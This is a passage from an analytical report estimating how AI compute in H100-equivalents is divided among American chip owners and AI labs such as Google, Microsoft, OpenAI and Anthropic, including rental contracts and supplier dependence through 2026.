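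Subtracting both groups leaves 0.4 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that could belong to unlisted American owners, which would bring the national total to 16.1 to 17.4 million. A safer range is 16 to 18 million, because the two groups may overlap and foreign companies also buy chips outside sovereign projects. This range accounts for uncertainty about who holds the unlisted chips, but not for errors in the figures for the seven listed companies.

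| Owner | Stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of a 17 million total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 29% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | – | 20% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | – | 15% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 14% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | – | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 5% |
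| SpaceX (xAI) | 554,000 | 554,000–714,000 | 3% |
| Tesla | 120,000 (September 2025) | – | 1% |
| Other neoclouds, government laboratories and remaining firms | about 1.2 million | 0.2–2.2 million (implied by the range for the total) | 7% |

Google's share would be 31% if the true total were 16 million and 28% if it were 18 million. The other shares would change in the same proportion.

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch AI's totals as round numbers without intervals. Epoch AI's estimates of Google's and Meta's Nvidia chips could each be off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. Microsoft's stock is mostly Nvidia chips, so the estimate of its total may have a similar error, which would put it between 2.7 and 4.5 million.

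Google's first place is fairly secure despite these errors. If the number of chips of its own design were at the bottom of the estimated interval, Google would still hold about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia had sold 30% more than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft's stock would rise to about 4.4 million, but Google's would rise to about 5.3 million because it owns Nvidia chips too. The order of Amazon and Meta is much less certain, because the gap between them is smaller than the error in either figure.

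These figures are nearly a year old, and the stock has grown quickly since. World sales had reached about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that total compute then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would make the world stock about 31 million by mid-2026. If American firms still owned 80 to 90% of it, they had 25 to 28 million. Nobody has yet published a breakdown of this larger stock by owner, so the shares for the end of 2025 remain the best available.

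### What the largest owners hold

Three-quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google's TPUs amounted to 3.73 million H100-equivalents and its Nvidia chips to 1.23 million. The TPU total had quadrupled from 0.92 million a year earlier, largely because the newer chips were more powerful. Google received about two million TPUs in 2024 and about two million more in 2025. The 2025 deliveries added 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so the average new chip was at least three times as powerful as the average older one.

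Making its own chips also lets Google buy more compute for its money. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 to 13 billion on TPUs in 2025, or about $4,500 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, bought as complete racks with networking, cost up to $50,000 each, or up to $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The two prices cover different equipment, since Google must also pay for servers, networking and buildings. Its total spending on TPU data centres was probably several times its spending on the chips. But the price difference helps explain how Google could own the most compute without the largest capital budget.

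Amazon also designs its own chips, but they make up a smaller share of its stock. A Trainium2 performs about 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents. The 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon announced in February 2026 come to about 920,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a third of Amazon's total, and most of the remaining 1.5 million or so must come from Nvidia chips.

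Network World instead describes Amazon as relying about equally on AMD and Trainium. "AMD" is probably a mistake for "Nvidia", because Epoch AI knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon, which considered offering them to cloud customers but decided against it after seeing weak demand. Epoch AI trusts its Trainium figures less than any others in *AI Chip Sales*. Amazon's announcement removes most of the doubt about the number of Trainium2s, but not about its older chips or its purchases from Nvidia.

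Microsoft buys nearly all its AI chips. It was Nvidia's largest customer in both 2024 and 2025, and it is probably AMD's second-largest after Meta. If the ratio of Microsoft's AMD chips to Meta's is the same as Omdia estimated for 2024, Microsoft has about 0.3 million H100-equivalents from AMD, which leaves a little over three million from Nvidia. Microsoft also designs an accelerator called Maia, but Epoch AI leaves it out because Microsoft makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

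About 80% of Meta's AI compute comes from Nvidia chips (1.84 million H100-equivalents) and 20% from AMD chips (0.46 million). The AMD figure could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.61 million because it depends heavily on one outside estimate of who bought AMD's chips. Epoch AI's total of 2.31 million excludes the hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips that Meta has installed. Their combined computing power in 2025 was probably small, but leaving them out makes the total more likely to be too low than too high. Unlike the other three large owners, Meta had no cloud division in 2025 and used its chips itself.

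Oracle joined the largest owners only recently. Its capital spending was about $7 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Well over half of its chips probably arrived in 2025, and nearly all of them came from Nvidia. In 2025 it also announced two AMD clusters with a combined 80,000 chips, but most were not due until 2026. CoreWeave expanded almost as abruptly, from 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 to about 520,000 two years later, including those not yet installed.

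SpaceX is a large owner because it acquired xAI, which built two data centres near Memphis. Epoch AI is more confident about these sites than about most others, since SpaceX is now a listed company and has disclosed many of the chip counts. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells. Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 Blackwells. As each Blackwell is worth about 2.53 H100s,

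Colossus 1: 200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 = about 276,000 H100-equivalents
Colossus 2: 110,000 × 2.53 = about 278,000 H100-equivalents

The upper end of SpaceX's interval allows for some of another 110,000 Blackwells already running at Colossus 2, a group that was complete by April 2026. By the middle of the year the two sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the American stock if the extrapolation above is right. SpaceX still owns all of this compute, including what it rents to Anthropic and other companies. xAI reportedly also owns or uses smaller data centres in Portland and in Georgia, where its Atlanta site has about 12,000 chips.

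The remaining American owners are the hardest to count. After CoreWeave, the best-known American neoclouds include Lambda and Crusoe. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds when size is measured in H100-equivalents, those 15 own fewer than 852,000 in total, and not all of them are American. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents with unlisted owners. Both can be true only if much of that compute belongs to very small neoclouds or to companies outside the United States and Europe. This is another reason to estimate the American remainder at closer to one million H100-equivalents than three million.

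The main government owners are the national laboratories, which use AI chips for scientific simulations as well as machine learning. They were among the chief buyers of AMD's MI300A, a chip designed largely for scientific computing. Epoch AI does not estimate the laboratories' total but counts every MI300A under "Other". Nvidia is not a large owner of running chips. It held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales, but the owner data exclude these unsold goods. Nvidia's researchers rent at least some of their compute from neoclouds.

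### What a count of Nvidia chips leaves out

Many public comparisons count only Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia's sales are the easiest to trace, and so omit about a third of new compute. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five largest chip makers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's TPUs added 976,000, AMD's chips 226,000, Amazon's 221,000 and Huawei's 132,000. Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed at least until the end of 2025, so counting only Nvidia's chips understates their compute far more than their competitors'.

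| Owner | All chips, end of 2025 | Nvidia chips only |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | a little over 3 million |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 1.2–1.5 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.8 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | about 1 million |

With every chip included, Google has over 40% more compute than Microsoft. If only Nvidia chips count, Microsoft has about 2.5 times as much as Google, and Google falls from first to third or fourth. Amazon's total shrinks by 40 to 50%, which drops it clearly behind Meta. The range for Amazon's Nvidia chips is wide because subtracting Trainium from Amazon's reported total gives a higher number than Epoch AI's estimate, which assigns Amazon and Google roughly equal shares of Nvidia's sales.

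Estimates that count Google's TPUs but not Amazon's Trainium chips still understate Amazon's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for mid-2024, which Voronoi turned into a chart, used Nvidia's revenue and TPU shipments. It put Google at 1.24 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft at 660,000, Meta at 400,000 and Amazon at 290,000. Amazon's total was less than half of Microsoft's, whereas the 2025 figures, which include Trainium, put it at over 70%. Much of that change reflects the Trainium2 chips that Amazon installed in 2025, which the earlier method would have missed.

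Counting only Nvidia chips also understates Google's spending on AI. Omdia estimates that Google bought about a third as many Nvidia chips as Microsoft in 2024, but Google also bought roughly two million TPUs that year.

### How the division has changed since 2023

Microsoft and Meta bought roughly equal numbers of AI chips when the AI boom began. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses estimates that each received about 150,000 H100s in 2023. Omdia's counts imply that Microsoft bought 2.2 times as many Nvidia chips as Meta in 2024. Meta may have bought more than Omdia thought, since it had planned to buy about 50% more than Omdia counted. Epoch AI's shares for 2025 imply a ratio of about 1.6, with Microsoft buying close to two million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and Meta about 1.2 million.

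Google bought about 0.8 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2025, but its TPUs added more than three times as much compute. The table compares the four owners for which Epoch AI or the companies provide year-end figures for both years.

| Owner | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 million | 4.98 million | 3.7× |
| SpaceX (xAI), running chips | 167,000 | 554,000 | 3.3× |
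| CoreWeave, running chips | about 249,000 | 781,000 | 3.1× |
| Meta | 829,000 | 2.31 million | 2.8× |
| World | about 6.7 million | about 20 million | 3× |

Of these owners, only Google clearly gained share, going from about 20% of the world's compute to 25%. CoreWeave and SpaceX grew at close to the world's rate, so they roughly kept their shares rather than taking any from the hyperscalers. Meta's share may have fallen slightly, but the difference between its 2.8-fold growth and the world's threefold growth is well within the margin of error.

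Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its first version of this estimate showed a similar rise, from about 60% to two-thirds. The shares in that version were lower mainly because it double-counted Oracle's chips, which inflated the world total.

That gain seems to have stopped by the end of 2025. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said, its sales growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Epoch AI set the five companies' combined share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 53% for that quarter, down from over 55% for the year as a whole. Combining this with the shipments for the last quarter of 2025 gives a rough estimate of how much new compute went to the five:

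Nvidia: 53% of 2.96 million = about 1.6 million
TPUs and Trainium: 0.98 million + 0.22 million = 1.2 million
AMD: most of 0.23 million = about 0.2 million
Total: about 3 million of 4.5 million, or two-thirds

The hyperscalers own 71% of the stock of compute but receive two-thirds of new deliveries, so their share is falling slowly. This is thin evidence because it covers only one quarter, and the quarters used for Nvidia's revenue and for the shipments do not match exactly. But the calculation does show that the hyperscalers bought only about half of Nvidia's chips, and that their lead in total compute depended on the chips Google and Amazon made for themselves.

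Spending plans for 2026 suggest that the largest owners will keep growing quickly. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a tally of the companies' own guidance to investors, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent just under $305 billion in the first half of the year. They spent more in the second quarter alone than the $155 billion they spent in all of 2023. Their combined guidance for the year rose from over $640 billion in January to at least $735 billion in July.

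| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Guidance for 2026, as of July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | the highest of the four | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | $175–190 billion |
| Google | about $90 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $130–145 billion |

Google plans to more than double its spending, Meta to nearly double its own, and Microsoft to increase its by 60 to 70%. If each dollar buys a similar amount of compute at Google and Microsoft, Google will move further ahead. The comparison is rough because these budgets also pay for buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Google's position also depends on its TPUs, which made up about 22% of the compute that the five largest chip makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the growth rate of the whole market in its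 title. If TPU deliveries grow more slowly than that, their share of new compute will fall. Some TPUs also now go to other firms.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has told investors that it expects to double its power capacity in 2026, from 850 megawatts to about 1,700, and to spend $30 to 35 billion. The added 850 megawatts would support roughly 380,000 to 410,000 Blackwell chips, or about one million H100-equivalents. That would bring CoreWeave's total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 2.3 times as many as at the end of 2025, and newer chips could raise it somewhat. Quarterly sales of AI compute worldwide have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so CoreWeave would roughly keep its share. Its plans do not suggest that it is overtaking the hyperscalers.

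The more important new entrants may be AI developers that used to rent nearly all their compute. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) describes the AI laboratories as becoming hyperscalers themselves. The clearest case is Anthropic's order for TPUv7s. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, at about 1,700 watts per chip including its share of the server and network. If the chips all arrive, Anthropic will acquire about as much compute in one year as SpaceX held in mid-2026. Some of those TPUs would previously have added to Google's stock.

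The growth of these owners is unlikely to change the top of the ranking soon. A company with 1.4 million H100-equivalents would have ranked fifth at the end of 2025, but Google alone added 3.6 million during that year. More likely, the four largest owners will keep most of the American stock while their combined share falls by a few percentage points.

### Leased data centres and special-purpose companies

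The new data centres cost so much that the hyperscalers are turning to outside financing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. One way to pay for a large site is to set up a special-purpose company, a separate business that exists only to own that project. Outside investors and lenders finance this company, and the technology company rents the finished site from it.

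Meta is using this arrangement for Hyperion, its planned data centre in Louisiana. The effect on Meta's owner share depends on what the special-purpose company owns. If it owns only the land, buildings and power equipment, Meta still buys the chips and clearly owns them. If it owns the chips too, Meta's share depends on how ownership is defined. Suppose such a company held 500,000 H100-equivalents and Meta owned 20% of the company. Splitting the chips by financial stake would give Meta 100,000, while assigning them to whoever controls them would give it all 500,000. Epoch AI assigns chips by control, which better reflects what a firm can do with its machines but is a poor measure of its assets.

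Colossus 2 is the largest case of shared ownership in the existing figures. SpaceX owns it jointly with outside investors, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to xAI for simplicity. At the end of 2025, the site accounted for half of xAI's compute. Without it, the company's share of American compute would fall from a little over 3% to 1.6%. By mid-2026, the site accounted for about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so SpaceX's total now depends much more on how the investors' stake is counted. If the investors are American, the American total is unaffected.

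Other sites have different owners for the building and the chips. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site, while Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment. OpenAI uses the equipment but has no known stake in it or the site. Stargate, the joint venture announced in January 2025 that the site is named after, has no known stake in them either. The chips count as Oracle's, and Oracle appears to both legally own and control the equipment.

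Leasing also distorts the spending figures that analysts use to check chip counts. Oracle leases its sites and pays nothing on them until they are finished, so it spent most of its $35 billion on equipment, whereas Google's $90 billion also covered buildings. If Meta moves more construction into special-purpose companies, its reported capital spending may likewise omit part of its investment, and comparing its budget with Google's would understate Meta's growth.

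Cloud contracts also make it hard to separate hyperscalers' compute from that of neoclouds. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If that customer also used 72% of CoreWeave's chips, it used about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Assigning them to Microsoft would raise its share of US AI compute from 20% to about 24% and cut CoreWeave's from 5% to 1.4%. A count by owner assigns these chips to CoreWeave, but much of the apparent growth of neoclouds has come from hyperscalers renting their machines.

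## How much compute do OpenAI, Anthropic and other US labs use, whoever owns it?

The five largest American AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of the compute that American firms had running. OpenAI and Anthropic together used almost half of the 6.1 million, although they owned hardly any chips. Epoch AI gives the following estimates.

| Developer | In use, end of 2024 | In use, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of running American stock, end of 2025 |
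|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 13% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 5% |

The last column assumes that 12 million of the 17 million H100-equivalents that American firms owned were running. If chips take one quarter to install, the number running was closer to 13.6 million, and OpenAI's share would be 13%. If they take two quarters, the number was about 10.2 million, and its share would be 17%.

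The five developers' combined use grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled, so their use rose from about 22% of all the AI compute ever sold to about 31%. The growth of individual developers is less certain. Anthropic's apparent 5.7-fold increase compares a 2024 figure based on its cloud spending with a 2025 figure based on electrical power, and the 2024 figure for DeepMind is largely a guess.

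The estimated ranges for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because it raised about 50% more money in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nobody has published how much each provides, but their shares can be roughly estimated.

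Oracle's Abilene site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents running in September 2025. CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 20% of it from a customer that was almost certainly OpenAI. If OpenAI also used 20% of the chips CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025, it used about 160,000 H100-equivalents there. Subtracting both from OpenAI's total leaves 1.33 million, or 76% of the total, most of which must have come from Microsoft.

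OpenAI's accounts also point to Microsoft as the main supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. That figure measures spending rather than compute, leaves out research costs and may cover more than chip rental, so its closeness to 76% is partly coincidence. The remainder is more likely to overstate Microsoft's share than understate it, because Abilene may have grown after September and OpenAI may have had smaller suppliers.

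Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100-equivalents. Its 1.74 million figure for OpenAI probably excludes this compute. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from this service until April 2026 but now receives none, so there is little reason to count those chips as OpenAI's.

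Stargate is the name of both a joint venture and a group of data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX announced the venture in January 2025, with plans to spend up to $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of capacity. By September 2025 the partners had named sites with almost seven gigawatts planned. The 250,000 H100-equivalents at the Abilene campus would have needed about 0.2 gigawatts if they were all Blackwell chips, or 3% of the capacity planned at those sites. A year later, Epoch AI still described Abilene as the only Stargate campus in operation.

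OpenAI has also agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom. Neither deal had produced much running capacity by the end of 2025. Adding these figures to Stargate's 10 gigawatts could count the same capacity twice, because some of the chips may go into Stargate sites.

OpenAI's running compute has grown since the end of 2025, but no estimate for 2026 is as good as the one for that date. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If the price per unit of compute did not rise, OpenAI would end the year with more than five million H100-equivalents.

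### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google for compute in 2025. Its largest known site was Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon fills with its own Trainium chips for Anthropic. At the end of 2025 the main Rainier campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's Mississippi site had about 200,000 more, and Anthropic probably used most or all of them, though the evidence for this is weaker. Epoch AI concludes that the two campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, about half its total. The rest were Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips that Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google.

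A later disclosure supports this estimate. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. That is about 660,000 H100-equivalents and more than 70% of the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon had announced two months earlier.

SpaceX became a third large supplier in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Willison (2026) quotes this price from SpaceX's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. By October, further deals had brought Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

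| Supplier to Anthropic | Running capacity | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 660,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 (April 2026), plus Nvidia chips | Nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium by the end of 2026, up to 5 gigawatts in all |
| Google and Broadcom | No public figure | About 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031 |
| SpaceX | About 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 (from May 2026), plus part of Colossus 2 | More of SpaceX's Nvidia chips through 2029 |
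| Microsoft | No public figure | A $31.4 billion contract that starts in November 2026 |

The 3.5-gigawatt figure comes from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an article for investors. The Google and Broadcom entries may partly overlap with the chips Google rents to Anthropic through its cloud.

The rent that SpaceX charges Google gives a rough idea of how much capacity Anthropic's payments buy. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwells, which would be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. At the same rate, Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100-equivalents, enough for Colossus 1 and another 100,000 at Colossus 2.

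Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 allows a rough estimate of its total use. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term rentals that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The filing doesn't name the supplier of the short-term compute, but SpaceX reported almost exactly the same amount of revenue from its largest customer. If Anthropic paid $4.50 an hour for short-term compute and $1.40, a typical price for long contracts in 2025, for the rest, then

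Short-term: $5.0 billion ÷ (2,208 hours × $4.50) = about 0.5 million H100-equivalents
Long-term: $4.9 billion ÷ (2,208 hours × $1.40) = about 1.6 million H100-equivalents

The total of 2.1 million H100-equivalents is an average for the quarter and could be far from the true figure, because both prices are assumptions. Counting known additions gives a similar result. Anthropic had 1.19 million at the end of 2025, Project Rainier gained about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, and SpaceX supplied several hundred thousand more. Anthropic was probably using around two million by the autumn.

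### Why a parent company's stock overstates its lab's compute

An AI lab inside a larger company can use only part of its parent's stock of chips, because some are not yet running and many serve cloud customers or older products. The table shows Epoch AI's central estimates of each company's stock and the part available to its AI lab.

| Step, end of 2025 | Google | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
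| Compute owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million | 554,000 |
| Running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million | 554,000 |
| Lab's share of running compute | 46% | 52% | 100% |
| Rented chips and other sites | – | 91,000 | 61,000 |
| Compute the lab could use | 1.58 million | 996,000 | 635,000 |
| Lab's compute as a share of the compute owned | 32% | 43% | 115% |

The rows do not multiply exactly because each figure is the middle of its own simulated range. SpaceX's figure for compute owned covers only chips already running at Colossus, so its figure in the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

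Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of this still counts as DeepMind's, because the cloud business sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind received 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Only the 50–50 split comes from Google. The other two percentages are guesses, with ranges of 20 to 61% and 40 to 81%. Google's accounts make a large share for DeepMind plausible. In 2025, the company spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, which is close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also gets more compute per dollar. But its search, advertising, maps and translation services need AI chips too.

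Meta has no comparable cloud business, but it needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. In early 2025 it said most of that year's capital spending would go to this core business. Some analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's AI chips, which would leave 40 to 50% for everything else. Epoch AI assigns a slightly higher share, 52%, to Meta's AI lab, though the lab's share could plausibly be from 33 to 81%.

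Meta is also becoming a large renter of compute. In 2025 it signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and the neocloud Nebius that would together cost $7 to 8 billion a year. Little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025. The full contracts would provide about 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents if each rents for roughly $1.34 an hour, as Epoch AI assumes.

xAI was the exception in 2025, because it had all of its parent's Colossus capacity to itself. This changed when SpaceX began renting to other companies. By mid-2026 Colossus had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the loss of Colossus 1 left SpaceXAI with at most about 1.1 million.

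### Moving rented chips from owner to user

A table of compute by user has to count each rented chip under the firm using it instead of the firm that owns it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were renting enough chips to change the ranking of American firms, even though the number from each supplier is known only approximately.

The starting point is running chips, since a tenant cannot use chips that are still in storage. For Google, Meta, CoreWeave and SpaceX, the calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates of running compute. For Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, it assumes that about three-quarters of the stock was running, as at Meta. It then makes these moves:

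- OpenAI receives 1.33 million H100-equivalents from Microsoft, 0.25 million from Oracle and 0.16 million from CoreWeave.
- Anthropic receives 0.60 million in Trainium chips from Amazon. The remaining 0.59 million comes from Amazon and Google in equal parts, which is a guess.
- Microsoft receives 0.35 million from CoreWeave, because it provided about 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026.

| Company | Running compute owned (millions) | After moving rented chips (millions) | Rank before | Rank after |
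|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.42 | 3.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 2.60 | 1.62 | 2 | 4 |
| Amazon | 1.90 | 1.00 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta | 1.72 | 1.72 | 4 | 3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.78 | 0.27 | 5 | 9 |
| Oracle | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6 | 8 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.55 | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI | about 0 | 1.74 | – | 2 |
| Anthropic | about 0 | 1.19 | – | 5 |
| Total | 11.72 | 11.72 | | |

Counting chips by user instead of owner doesn't change the total, because it only moves chips from one company's count to another's. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's use to the owners' stocks without first subtracting it would give 14.65 million, which is 25% too high. This mistake is easy to make when chips are rented through a chain of companies. If CoreWeave owns a chip, Microsoft rents it and OpenAI trains a model on it, all three might include it in their capacity, but it belongs only in OpenAI's user share.

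Google's first place does not depend on the guesses. Even if it supplied all of Anthropic's chips other than Trainium, Google would still have 2.8 million. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft are too close to rank confidently. Amazon's drop in the ranking is more certain, because Project Rainier alone accounts for about a quarter of its running compute.

The cloud companies do not use all of the remaining compute themselves, because they also have thousands of smaller customers. About half of Google's 3.13 million went to DeepMind, and the other half served search, advertising and other cloud customers. In the first table, which counts only DeepMind's half for Google, OpenAI ranks first among AI developers.

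The same exercise for early 2027 may change SpaceX's position most. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by then, or about 2.1 million together with Colossus 1. Once all the capacity arrives, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, enough to rent about 940,000 H100-equivalents at the price Google pays. Google has rented 280,000, and Reflection AI, a small model developer, pays enough for about 45,000. That would leave SpaceX about 800,000 for its own lab, fewer than Anthropic would be using at the same sites.

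### What renting does to control

A developer that rents a whole cluster can usually choose what runs on it, and can move chips from serving customers to training a new model. It has less control when a cloud company hosts its models for other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that this hosting accounted for about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but Anthropic may not be able to use those chips for research.

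How long a tenant can keep its machines depends on its contract, which typically runs for five years and sometimes for ten. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by KSL about a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, gives unusually detailed terms.

| Supplier | Value in the September 2026 draft | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Not stated | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
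| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Not cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
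| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated | Supply of AI computing capacity |

Most of these terms require the tenant to pay but don't necessarily guarantee that it will get chips on time or at a fixed price. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers could reduce its compute, raise the price or end the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop competing models, and Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns they might "prioritize their own compute needs". They can also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders.

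SpaceX has the clearest power to reclaim its chips. Either side can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX cancelled after delivering all the chips, Anthropic could lose more than 900,000 H100-equivalents in about three months, by the estimate above, and would find it hard to replace them quickly. SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue, since its largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5% of the total in the third quarter of 2026. The 90-day notice term also makes it easy for Anthropic to leave when cheaper long-term capacity arrives, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX first.

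A tenant with an exclusive site has more security than one with a share of a general cloud, because the owner would have to find a new tenant for a whole campus if the relationship ended. Project Rainier and Abilene are each mainly or entirely for one developer. Exclusivity can also favour the owner. In January 2025 Microsoft obtained the right of first refusal on new cloud capacity for OpenAI, so OpenAI could use another supplier only if Microsoft declined.

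The suppliers have financial reasons to keep serving the labs that rent their compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and buy its products. Anthropic has also built software to run its work on Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, so it depends less on any one supplier than a developer tied to a single type of chip. But the three companies remain important as suppliers and as sellers of its models.

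*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace such links among AI companies. Its authors argue that firms controlling scarce inputs can set the terms of access for others. Their data cannot show how strong that power is here, because public documents leave out private deals. Anthropic's terms are known only because it is selling shares, and much less is public about OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle.

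Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips and data centres from partners that secure and run the sites. The Broadcom leases cast doubt on the earlier expectation that Anthropic would own its TPUs outright. Anthropic may legally be a tenant, but a lease that neither side can cancel gives it nearly as much control as ownership would. Under Epoch AI's loose definition of an owner, those chips might well count as Anthropic's.

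### Why spending commitments are not present stock

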